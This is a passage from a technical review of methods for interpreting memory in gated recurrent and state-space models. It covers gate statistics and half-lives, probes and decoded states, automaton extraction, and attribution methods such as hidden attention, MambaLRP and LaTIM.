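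The same study included gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. A GRU has an update gate, which mixes the old state with a new candidate, and a reset gate, which scales how much of the old state goes into that candidate. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the reset gates were almost never right-saturated and the update gates were rarely left-saturated. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that this layer barely used its previous state. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurements support, because an update gate that stays just above 0.1 keeps nearly 90% of the old state at each step, giving it a half-life of more than six characters.

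Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, found a different pattern in a GRU with 15 units. The network read nested sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)" one word at a time and had to give the answer. Some of its update gates held the old state much of the time, and several reset gates were often shut. The saturation of a few gates varied with the length of the expression. The task may explain the contrast, since a network doing arithmetic has to keep track of a running result and its signs through the brackets. Depth may also matter, because in a three-layer network the higher layers can provide long-term storage instead of the first.

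The two studies also define the GRU update gate in opposite ways, so one set of plots has to be reversed before the two can be compared. The gate multiplies the new content in Karpathy and colleagues' equations and the old content in Hupkes and colleagues'. A right-saturated update gate therefore replaces the state in the first study and preserves it in the second. Hupkes and colleagues found such statistics "not easy to interpret" and then decoded the network's hidden state instead.

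### Time scales in current language models

Modern recurrent layers contain many parallel memories, called heads, each with its own decay. *GateSight* (2026) reports half-lives for all 2,304 Gated DeltaNet heads in Qwen3.8-27B, measured over 2,428 documents of web text, questions and answers, mathematics and code. The median was about 24 tokens. Every Gated DeltaNet layer had some heads with half-lives under 5 tokens and others over 1,000. The documents were only 750 to 1,250 tokens long, so the longest half-lives were inferred from decay rates rather than observed directly.

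These time scales depended very little on the text. Rankings of the heads by half-life correlated at 0.990 to 0.997 between documents. The parameters that set each head's decay when the input contributes nothing predicted the measured half-lives with a correlation of 0.942. An interpreter could therefore sort the heads into fast and slow from the released weights, without running the model.

A gate whose average value is similar across documents may still respond to its input. For example, a head that cut its memory at every paragraph break would have much the same average on any ordinary prose. If a gate responds to the relevance of particular words, its value varies from token to token, and averaging over a document removes that variation.

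Training can produce a range of time scales even when the architecture doesn't build one in. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 15 architecturally identical heads. After training, six kept content for 1 to 3 tokens and nine for 5 to 322. The paper calls these figures half-lives, but they are the times for content to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial value. By the formula above, the slowest head has a half-life of roughly 223 tokens.

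In some models, gate values also vary with depth. *GatedFWA* (2025), which adds a decaying memory to sliding-window attention, reports widely spread gate values in the lower layers and a sharp peak near 1 in the higher ones. It attributes this to the lower layers damping "noisy/local history" while the higher ones preserve long-range information. The distribution is compatible with that explanation but doesn't show whether the discarded content was noise. The pattern resembles the diffuse first layer that Karpathy and colleagues found ten years earlier in a very different architecture. It is not general, though, since the gate values in each Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.8-27B cover nearly the whole range.

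### Starting values

A gate with a value near 0 or 1 is hard to train. Most gates use the sigmoid function, whose slope at a gate value of $g$ is $g(1-g)$, or about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. A gate that starts close to 1 therefore receives only a small gradient, even if the task requires a different value.

Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2025), in *REGLA*, demonstrated this in gated linear attention. They started the gates at extreme values, some very high and some very low, and compared the distributions before and after training. Ordinary gates found it hard to leave the extremes. The researchers then added a second gate $r$, which slides the retention factor between a lower and an upper limit set by the first:

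$$F = (1-r)\,g^2 + r\left[1-(1-g)^2\right]$$

With $g$ at 0.99, the limits are 0.9801 and 0.9999, so $r$ alone can move the half-life between 34 steps and about 6,900. Gates refined in this way spread over a wide range during training. A histogram with every gate near 1 may therefore reflect little more than the starting value the engineer chose, so readers need to compare it with the histogram from before training.

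Lu and colleagues also noticed that the learned gates tended to settle well below 1, and they suggested that language models may favour local information. A study by Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, gives this idea firmer support, because there the gates began near 1 and training moved them away. Oskin added small memory units to the feed-forward layers of a 125-million-parameter Transformer, the layers that normally process each token separately. One type of unit computes

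$$E_t = \max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1})$$

where $M_t$ measures how strongly the current token has some feature and $\gamma$ is the unit's retention factor. At $\gamma = 1$ the unit would stay on for ever once the feature had appeared. The factors started at about 0.99, a half-life of 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life was 1.52 tokens, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.63. The largest factor among the 1,536 units of this type was 0.963, or about 18 tokens.

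These units moved away from a starting value near 1, whereas most of the ordinary gates in the experiment by Lu and colleagues did not. This is probably because 0.99 is not very extreme. A bias of 10 would start a gate at 0.99995, where the slope is about 200 times smaller. Oskin's result comes from a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large and uniform movement.

Each unit has one fixed factor $\gamma$, the same for every token, so it cannot forget less important items sooner. Any selection has to happen in $M_t$, when the feature enters. The factors don't show what the units detect, so Oskin also looked at which tokens raise $M_t$ and which next words the unit's output favours. One unit responded to "more" and "less" and favoured "than". In the four examples Oskin inspected by hand, the favoured word came one or two tokens after the trigger. That distance fits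 the half-life well, but the half-life alone would fit any other short-range role equally well.

### Forgetting that keeps a computation stable

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) found that a network can use low retention factors for something other than clearing out material it no longer needs. The paper added an LSTM-style cell to looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so each memory step is one repeat of the block rather than one token. The task was Rule 30, a chaotic rule that computes each row of 64 binary cells from the row before, and each repeat had to produce the next row.

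At the sixtieth repeat, the average forget gate value was between 0.18 and 0.31, and fewer than 6% of gate values exceeded 0.95. A constant factor in that range gives a half-life of about half a repeat. Kavuncu and Hafez concluded that the cell was a fast-decaying side channel rather than a long-term store.

The side channel was still essential. Skipping a single read from the cell left no row correct at the sixtieth repeat in any of the five trained models. Without a forget gate, only two of five models stayed accurate that far, because small errors accumulated in the cell. An ordinary looped Transformer with no cell failed between repeats 18 and 31, but multiplying its carried state by a fixed 0.9 at each repeat kept all five models accurate to repeat 60. A fixed multiplier scales everything in the state equally, so forgetting helped here by shrinking errors rather than by selecting content.

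The study also shows that information can far outlast the half-life of the numbers that carry it. One variant kept only about 14% of its carried state per repeat, a half-life of about a third of a repeat, yet it still produced perfect rows at repeat 60 because the block rewrote the row every time. A network with such a short half-life can't store information passively over long gaps, but it can still preserve information by rewriting it.

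The same kind of cell became a store when the network was trained on a different task, so the architecture alone does not make it a side channel. Kavuncu and Hafez trained other copies of the same design to recall earlier rows, then swapped the cells of two inputs just before recall. When one copy had to recall the row from two steps back, it returned the other input's row in 99.6% of tests.

### Gates that follow a marked boundary

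Gate statistics are reliable evidence of time scales, of gates whose values never change and so control nothing, and of how far training has moved a gate from its starting value. They are less reliable for matching gates to meaningful structure in the data, though researchers are often tempted to use them that way. An early study of speech synthesis shows how such matching can go wrong.

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, trained an LSTM to turn linguistic features into the acoustic parameters of speech, in frames of 5 milliseconds. They averaged its 256 forget gates at each frame and plotted the result over time. The average peaked at the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and declined within each one. Wu and King acknowledged that this match was "not surprising", because the input features already included the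 identity of each phoneme and the position of the frame within it. The plot doesn't show that the network discovered how speech divides into sounds, since a gate that only tracked the position feature would produce the same pattern.

The forget gate's name also makes this plot easy to misread, because a peak means that the cells retained more at the boundaries, not less. The average may also hide cells that cleared their contents there, since rising gate values in most cells can mask falling values in the rest.

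Wu and King trained another network with the forget gate fixed at 1, and listeners preferred the full LSTM in 74.3% of comparisons and the altered network in 20.3%. Removing the input gate or the output gate made no significant difference. Like the comparison of LSTM variants by Greff and colleagues, the forget gate result shows that the network needed to forget, but it doesn't show when the network needed to do so.

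A breakdown by type of content comes closer to showing what a memory keeps than an average gate value does. *First Passage Attention* (2026) reports such a breakdown for a form of attention in which each stored key can drop out separately. In one head, 93% of capitalised words but no digits were still available 256 positions later. An average could not have revealed this preference, though the researchers picked the head by inspection, and a preference for capitalised words may not match what the task needs. In a head with a single retention factor, each step of decay weakens everything already stored by the same proportion, so decay alone cannot drop a recent digit and keep an older name. In such a head, any preference by type has to come from what the network writes or overwrites, and finding it would require breaking down each token's effective weight by type.

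## Decoding the stored contents to test a guessed algorithm

Researchers who study a trace usually guess at the algorithm behind it. Graves and colleagues condensed their copying trace into a short program, and Jayram and colleagues named strategies such as Skip and Overwrite. An experimenter can test such a guess by decoding a memory cell, which means recovering a known quantity from the numbers in it. If a network really writes a list into neighbouring cells in order, the cell it wrote at the third step has to hold the third item in every run, whatever that item is.

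### Reversing a list

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) devised a procedure for testing a guessed algorithm, because earlier studies had stopped at conjectures from single runs. They gave the same kind of LSTM controller either a tape, which makes it in effect a neural Turing machine, or a stack, where the network can read only the top cell. At each step the stack model assigns probabilities to actions such as pushing a new vector or popping two old ones, and the memory becomes the weighted average of the outcomes. If the model assigns 0.9 to a push and 0.1 to leaving the stack unchanged, the new top cell is 0.9 times the new vector plus 0.1 times the old top vector.

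The first task was to reverse a list of random nine-bit vectors. Both models trained on lists of up to five vectors and could also reverse longer ones. The tests used lists of up to ten vectors and counted a reversal as correct only if every vector was right. The stack model learned faster.

To find out how the models did it, Wang and colleagues ran each on 500 lists of equal length, so that a given step meant the same thing in every run. They used only nine different vectors, the binary codes for 1 to 9, which gave every item a label. Then they averaged the gates and memory actions over the 500 runs. For the tape they plotted the expected address,

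$$p_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, i$$

which is the average cell number, weighted by the read or write weighting. The write address moved one way as the items arrived and the read address moved back the other way during the answer. Wang and colleagues turned this into pseudocode: put the first item in cell 17, step forward for each new item, wrap round from cell 19 to cell 0, and after the end marker read backwards from the last cell written. A list of five would occupy cells 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1.

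(Expected addresses are easy to misread on a ring like this. If the weight falls half on cell 19 and half on its neighbour, cell 0, the formula gives 9.5, and the cells around 9 may have no weight at all.)

To test the pseudocode, Wang and colleagues then collected the 500 vectors stored in a chosen cell at a chosen step and labelled each with the item that should be there according to the pseudocode. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours close when drawing high-dimensional points in a plane. Vectors with the same label formed compact clusters for both models. As a control, they also labelled cells according to a wrong hypothesis, and those labels were scattered.

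The control shows that t-SNE doesn't produce tidy clusters for just any labelling, but it is a lenient control. The items in a random list are independent of one another, so labelling a cell with the wrong item is no better than labelling it at random. Most serious alternatives to the pseudocode would be much closer to it than random labelling is.

### Arithmetic on a stack

The second task was arithmetic without brackets, in which multiplication and remainder take precedence over addition and subtraction. The model keeps only the last digit of every intermediate result, so each one is a whole number from 0 to 9, and the experimenter has plenty of examples of every value. Training used expressions with up to 14 additions and subtractions, and only the stack model generalised to the tests, which went up to 20.

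Its averaged traces had a regular pattern. At each plus or minus the probability of a push fell to zero and the stack emptied. At each multiplication or remainder sign the model pushed something. Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that keeps a provisional total and corrects it when a high-priority operator arrives. For 8 + 6 × 3 mod 2 − 4 it runs as follows:

| Symbol read | Current term | Provisional total | Top of the stack |
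|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| + | 8 | 8 | empty |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| × | 6 | back to 8 | 6 and × |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| mod | 8 | back to 8 | 8 and mod |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| − | 0 | 8 | empty |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After the 6, the total is 8 + 6 = 14, which becomes 4. The multiplication sign means the 6 should not have been added yet, so the algorithm goes back to 8 and stores the 6 with its operator until the next number arrives.

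The t-SNE plots again showed clear clusters for the proposed labels and disorder for a wrong label. But a network that waited to add until the term was complete would also store 6 with × at the fourth step, so clusters in that cell fit both algorithms. The proposed algorithm also keeps the earlier total and the pending plus or minus in the controller, so plots of memory cells can't confirm that part. Wang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, from a handful of plots.

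The stack empties at plus and minus signs, so deletion depends on item type, as it does under the marker rules in the Ignore task. Here the rule also deletes items when they stop being useful, because a finished term is no longer needed once it is in the total.

### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues had already measured how well a hypothesised algorithm fits a network's hidden states. They applied a diagnostic classifier, now more often called a probe, to their 15-unit GRU for bracketed sums. A diagnostic classifier is a small model that receives the network's hidden state at each step and learns to predict the quantity the algorithm would hold at that step.

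One candidate algorithm, the recursive one, solves each bracket separately and keeps unfinished results on a stack. The other, the cumulative one, adds or subtracts every number as soon as it arrives, so it needs to store only signs and a running total. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), after the 3, the recursive algorithm holds −1 and the cumulative one holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode with 93% accuracy on expressions of the same length.

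This comparison is more informative than one with scrambled labels, because the rejected hypothesis is a sensible way to solve the task. The fit was still imperfect, since the classifiers did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative algorithm, and the decoded total changed gradually where the algorithm's total jumps.

Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it would read out information without doing complex computation of its own, but a linear classifier can still add. If a network stored 5, −2 and +3 in three units, the classifier could give each unit a weight of 1 and output 6, although the network had never computed a total. Because the GRU's own output layer was also linear, a linear classifier was bound to find the answer at the end of any expression the network solved. The evidence for a running total therefore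 comes from the steps before the end.

### Extracting an automaton

Another approach derives the algorithm from the stored contents without guessing it first. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, converted trained networks into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol, so a person can trace it by hand.

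Hou and Zhou's simplest networks had to recognise 0110 among the 16 possible sequences of four binary digits. Hou and Zhou recorded the hidden state after every digit, grouped the 64 resulting vectors into clusters, and treated each cluster as one state of an automaton. For each state and digit, they kept only the most frequent transition. They raised the number of clusters until the automaton classified every sequence correctly. Averaged over five training runs, this took 6 clusters for a network with one gate, 11 for a plain recurrent network, 11.2 for a GRU and 14.6 for an LSTM.

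Hou and Zhou concluded that a network needs some gating, but as little as possible. Five runs are weak evidence for ranking the networks, since the GRU needed anywhere from 7 to 25 clusters. On a harder task, spotting three zeros in a row, the one-gate network again needed the fewest clusters, but the LSTM did far better than the GRU.

The 0110 task also shows that several algorithms can fit the same evidence. The obvious automaton has five states after the start, one for each of the prefixes 0, 01, 011 and 0110, and one for sequences that have already failed. Merging the states for 0 and 0110 gives a four-state automaton that also classifies all 16 sequences correctly. The two automata differ on longer inputs such as 0110110, which the smaller one accepts and the larger one rejects, so we can't tell which the network learned from perfect accuracy at the tested length.

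On the harder task, the automata from the one-gate network agreed with the network's answers more often than with the correct answers. They had evidently reproduced some of its mistakes, which is better evidence that they match the network than accuracy alone.

### Probing the recurrent states of Mamba

These early methods worked on networks with at most about 2,000 memory values. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) probed two Mamba-2 language models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion parameters, whose recurrent state has 1,048,576 values per layer.

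The prompts name a person, present a long phonebook, and ask for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model could in principle ignore every other entry. A second version of each prompt has the word "target" before the right entry. Adding this word more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

The poor accuracy without the flag could come from a failure to store the entry or a failure to read it back. To find out which, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's state to predict the target's profession. They used 15,000 prompts per version and held out a fifth of them for testing. With the flag, the probes were consistently more accurate and succeeded at considerably earlier layers. Each probe had about 21 million weights, so a high score alone would be open to doubt. But the probes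 for the two versions were the same size, so the difference between their results is good evidence that the flag changes what the model stores.

Yarden and colleagues also trained probes to tell the target entry from the others, first using the vector that enters each layer and then using only the gates. With the flag, the probes could decode the distinction from the token vectors within one or two layers. Without it, decodability levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and decodability from the gates lagged several layers behind.

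This is close to the test of relevance-driven control proposed in the John and Mary example, since any entry can be the target and only the question determines which one is. However, the prompt gives the target's name twice before the phonebook begins, so gates that respond to repeated names would produce the same result. Mentioning a second person before the phonebook, without asking for their number, would distinguish the two explanations.

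Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, took the older approach of testing a complete algorithm. They trained a one-layer Mamba without gates or nonlinearities to read a list of key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. They proposed that the layer joins each token to the previous one, compresses both, and adds the pair to the state.

Comparing the weights directly would fail even if the guessed algorithm were right, because one layer can rotate its vectors in any direction and the next can undo the rotation. Koren and colleagues therefore predicted products of weight matrices that no such rotation can change. The trained weights had the predicted structure almost exactly, although the parts expected to simply copy were more intricate. The state looked like noise, but multiplying it by the appropriate matrices produced a readable table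 of keys and values.

The algorithm also predicts when recall will fail. For a state of size $N$, token vectors of size $D$, $F$ stored facts, a vocabulary of $V$ and a single query, the probability of a correct answer is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives about 19% when $N$ and $D$ are both 16 and about 81% when both are 32. Trained models followed the curve closely, though Koren and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each size. Predicting the rate of failure is a harder test than clustering. But nothing decays in this simplified model, so the result concerns writing and reading and has no bearing on forgetting.

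### Decoders that do the work themselves

A decoder's success reveals less about the memory when the decoder is more powerful. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes a method for finding what Mamba forgets by reconstructing the input text from its final state, using a decoder that starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model. This decoder can fill in a predictable word that the state never held, so some words that appear remembered may just be easy to guess.

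Control labels can measure how much of the computation a probe does itself. The experimenter invents a quantity that the task does not require and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. In the arithmetic task, this could be the running total after replacing each digit with an arbitrary number. If the probe predicts the invented total as well as the real one, it is probably doing the addition itself. Hupkes and colleagues did not run this control.

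Researchers can also decode a state without training a decoder on labels. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured how small changes in a recurrent state affect the model's last internal vector, averaged this over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, and used the average to translate states into words. They checked whether known intermediate steps appeared near the top of the word list. On order-of-operations problems, Mamba-2's state scored 0.795 out of 1, compared with 0.460 for the vectors that carry each token from layer to layer. Combining the two gave 0.807, which fell to 0.515 when they shuffled the positions of the state's values. On poetry, the same comparison was 0.114 against 0.092, so the method recovered almost nothing there.

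The state also kept some content readable for a long time. Towards the end of an 80-word list, an average of 6.7 earlier words were still among the top five at some layer.

### Information that the network never uses

A decoder can recover information perfectly from a state even when that information doesn't affect the model's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. A state stores a label $Z$, either 0 or 1, and the model scores its two possible answers as 0 and $Z-2$. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer and would be right half the time, even though a probe on the state would always identify the label correctly.

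The same thing can happen in trained networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could recover task variables from the two recurrent states of a puzzle-solving network. Deleting the directions that the probes used did about as little damage as deleting random ones. In small Transformers trained on nested brackets, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, decoded the nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67, yet removing it cost no accuracy on the harder versions of the task. (Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention layer does use such directions to decide where to look, so "unused" may be too strong.)

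To test a guessed algorithm, researchers can change the decoded content and check whether the output changes to match. Wang and Reid swapped one intermediate concept for another throughout Mamba-2's middle layers. The model gave the answer appropriate to the new concept in only 7 of 90 trials, though it had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly. Yarden and colleagues had more success when they copied gate values between flagged and unflagged prompts.

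Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models trained to count objects, swapping certain middle-layer vectors changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from those vectors.

A null result for Mamba also needs careful interpretation. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a probe on the final recurrent state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The probe classified all 1,043 test sentences the same way, so its correlation with the correct labels was zero, while probes on the model's outputs reached about 0.25. The states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and they concluded that the probe was receiving a nearly constant input.

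But a probe on the same kind of state reached 79.0% on a sentiment test, not far below the 80.5% and 84.4% for the outputs, so the states differed in ways a probe could use. How the data were prepared may explain part of the failure. Wagh and Singh averaged over one dimension of the state and then rescaled each vector separately, which does not remove a component shared by all sentences. Yarden and colleagues kept every value and standardised each one across prompts, which removes the shared component.

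## Tracing an output back to the stored inputs it came from

A probe can show that a memory holds an item, but not that a later read uses it. In a linear memory, researchers can calculate part of the answer, because every read is a sum with one term for each earlier input. Attribution methods compute these terms and then try to trace them through the rest of the network to the output.

### The effective weight

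Take a linear-attention memory with a retention factor $\alpha_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$, but no delta rule:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The memory starts empty, so after one step it holds $\beta_1 k_1 v_1^{\top}$. The second step multiplies this by $\alpha_2$ and adds $\beta_2 k_2 v_2^{\top}$. The third multiplies both terms by $\alpha_3$ and adds another. Continuing to step $t$ and reading with the query $q_t$ gives

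$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \beta_i \left(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\alpha_j\right)\left(k_i^{\top} q_t\right)$$

The effective weight $w_{t,i}$ is the product of input $i$'s write strength, every retention factor applied since it was written, and the match between its key and the query. If any of these factors is zero, the input contributes nothing to the read.

Suppose a memory stores John's location at step 1 under the key (1, 0) and Mary's at step 8 under the key (0, 1), with a retention factor of 0.9 at every step. At step 11, a question about John produces the query (1, 0).

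| Stored item | Write strength | Share retained | Key match | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's location | 0.8 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Mary's location | 1 | 0.9³ = 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The memory has kept Mary's location much better, but that location contributes nothing to the read because the query alone determines which location is read. A question about Mary would reverse the result without changing any earlier gate value. An observer who looked only at the gates would wrongly conclude that the network favours Mary.

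Unlike the read weightings of a neural Turing machine, effective weights don't have to sum to 1, and they are negative when a key and a query point in opposing directions. Different gate values can also produce the same effective weight, since a weak write followed by good retention can give the same weight as a strong write followed by decay.

The delta rule needs a longer formula, because each write depends on what is already stored. In the Gated DeltaNet update, as Cerruti and colleagues write it, a matrix takes the place of each retention factor:

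$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, q_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1}\, k_i, \qquad A_j = \alpha_j\left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\right)$$

In the earlier example of two keys with a dot product of 0.5, the values were 3 and 5, and a read with the older key returned 4.75. The formula gives these values effective weights of 0.75 and 0.5, which produce the same result, 0.75 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.75.

The same read can also be divided exactly in another way. The second write inserted a correction of 3.5 rather than the full 5, because the memory already returned 1.5 for the new key. Half of that correction appears in the read, so the total is 3 + 1.75 = 4.75. The older item contributes 2.25 in the first account and 3 in the second. Even an exact decomposition therefore depends on a convention for assigning the effect of an overwrite to an input.

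### Hidden attention in Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied this unrolling to Mamba. Each channel of a Mamba layer has its own small state $h_t$, which takes in one number $x_t$ per step:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The weight of input $j$ in output $i$ is then

$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\right)\bar B_j$$

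Here $\bar B_j$ combines the key and the write strength, the $\bar A_k$ are retention factors, and $C_i$ is the query. Arranged in a grid, these weights form a matrix like the attention matrix of a Transformer, which Ali and colleagues called hidden attention. (Researchers dispute whether even ordinary attention weights explain a Transformer's output.)

A tiny vision Mamba has 384 of these matrices in each layer, one per channel, while a comparable Transformer has three, one per attention head. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels and built three kinds of relevance map for image classifiers. The raw map also averages over layers. The rollout map multiplies the layers' matrices together, after adding a term for the connections that carry each token past a layer unchanged. The attribution map uses gradients for a particular class to explain why the model predicted that class.

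The maps were tested on ImageNet photographs in two ways. The perturbation test blanked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the model's accuracy as more were removed. Accuracy should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and slowly if the least relevant are. The segmentation test compared each map with the known outline of the object. All figures are percentages, with Mamba first and a Transformer second.

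| Map | Most relevant blanked first (lower is better) | Least relevant blanked first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 67.6 / 59.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 71.0 / 66.8 |
| Attribution | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 74.7 / 79.3 |

Ali and colleagues warned against using these scores to rank the two architectures. Mamba's accuracy was lower in five of the six perturbation comparisons, regardless of which pixels were blanked first. They suggested that Mamba may be more sensitive to blanked patches. Among the Mamba maps, attribution did best in one perturbation test and rollout did best in the other.

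The segmentation results are less informative about the memory. They show that the maps tend to cover the object, which helps locate it, but a faithful map would score badly if the classifier recognised a boat by the water around it.

The maps also reflect position. The model takes its answer from an extra token called the class token. Averaged over the test set, the patches nearest this token had the most influence, a pattern that decay alone would produce.

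### What the matrices leave out

The memory is only one part of a Mamba layer. A convolution before the memory mixes each token with the few that precede it, so the "input" at position $j$ already includes information from its neighbours. An output gate then multiplies the read, and a gate value near zero blocks an item even if its effective weight is large. The result still passes through a projection, a normalisation step and all the later layers. Averaging over channels can also hide an item that has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another.

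*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extends the matrices to most of these components and to other gated architectures. It reports better results than with the earlier version for Mamba.

The matrices also take the gate values as given, even though the inputs determine them. Effective weights can therefore trace where content came from, but they can't identify the input that caused a deletion, which matters especially for the study of forgetting. For example, if a full stop sets the retention factor to zero and writes nothing, it erases everything before it, yet its effective weight in every later read is zero.

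### Passing relevance backward

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) deals with the missing components by working backward from the output with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the model's score for its answer among the numbers in the layer below, then divides those shares in turn until it reaches the input tokens. The shares should add up to the original score at every layer. If a memory state of 10 consists of 9 carried over and 1 newly written, 90% of its relevance goes to the previous state and 10% to the new input.

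A basic version of the method multiplies each input by its gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that this breaks conservation at three places in Mamba: the SiLU activation function, the memory, and the output gate. The gate, for example, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, much like $y = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so multiplying input by gradient gives 18, twice the relevance available to distribute. They fix this by giving half the relevance to each factor. In the memory, they treat $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, so that relevance passes only through the stored content.

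To test the maps, they removed inputs in order of relevance and tracked the model's score for its answer. They did this twice, once removing the least relevant inputs first and once the most relevant first, then subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A larger difference indicates a better map. The table gives results for a 130-million-parameter Mamba judging film reviews and for a vision Mamba on ImageNet.

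| Method | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.012 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.657 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention, attribution | 1.190 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU fix | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP without the gate fix | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP without the memory fix | 0.577 | 0.144 |

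MambaLRP scored highest in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. No code was available for the language-model versions of the hidden-attention methods, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own. For images they used the original code, and MambaLRP's lead was just as clear. Hidden attention still did far better than a random order, so the effective weights carry information about what the model uses.

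Conservation alone can't explain this success, because a method that gave all the relevance to the first word of every text would also conserve the total. The evidence for the method comes from the removal test, which is imperfect because a picture with many blanked pixels is unlike anything the model saw in training.

The last row of the table shows that the maps became much more faithful when the method ignored the influence of inputs on the gates. The gates may still matter, but gradients through a long chain of multiplied gates are noisy, and leaving those gradients out gives a cleaner account of the content. As a result, MambaLRP, like hidden attention, gives a token no credit for making the memory keep or discard something else.

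Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to see how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They gave the 130-million-parameter model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread across the whole text. In one example, the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and the map highlighted earlier dates in the passage.

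### Splitting a layer's output token by token

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) stayed closer to the original unrolling. Its method, LaTIM, writes a layer's output at each position as a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token, and carries each vector through the convolution, the output gate and the projection. In Mamba-2, each vector also goes through a normalisation step, whose scaling the method holds fixed at its actual value. The size of each vector then measures how much that token contributed.

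SiLU makes it hard to split an output into contributions from each input, because it doesn't preserve sums. For example, its values at 2 and −2 are about 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52, but its value at their sum is 0. Pitorro and Treviso applied it to the pieces anyway and measured the error, which grew from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third. When they retrained the model without SiLU, the error fell to zero and the quality of its translations hardly changed (83.3 on a standard scale, compared with 83.4 with SiLU).

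Their copying experiment is a better test than segmentation because the task determines which inputs the model must use. A small Mamba had to repeat a random string of 50 tokens, so each copied token had to come from its counterpart in the original. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision at finding these pairs was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. On the original Mamba, its best variant scored 0.47, hidden attention 0.36 and MambaLRP 0.22. Pitorro and Treviso also counted the tokens on either side of the true counterpart as correct, after noticing that the models' maps were often off by one. That is reasonable for a layer with a convolution, but it means that the maps being tested influenced what counted as correct.

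For translation from German, the maps were compared with human word alignments. On the smaller original Mamba, LaTIM had an error rate of 0.46 at its best layer, and hidden attention had 0.84. When the methods had to produce one map for the whole model, LaTIM fell behind MambaLRP, with error rates of 0.68 and 0.50. LaTIM is therefore better for finding what one layer reads, while MambaLRP seems better at tracing contributions through many layers. However, these scores measure agreement with human alignments, and a model might choose a word because of a different part of the sentence.

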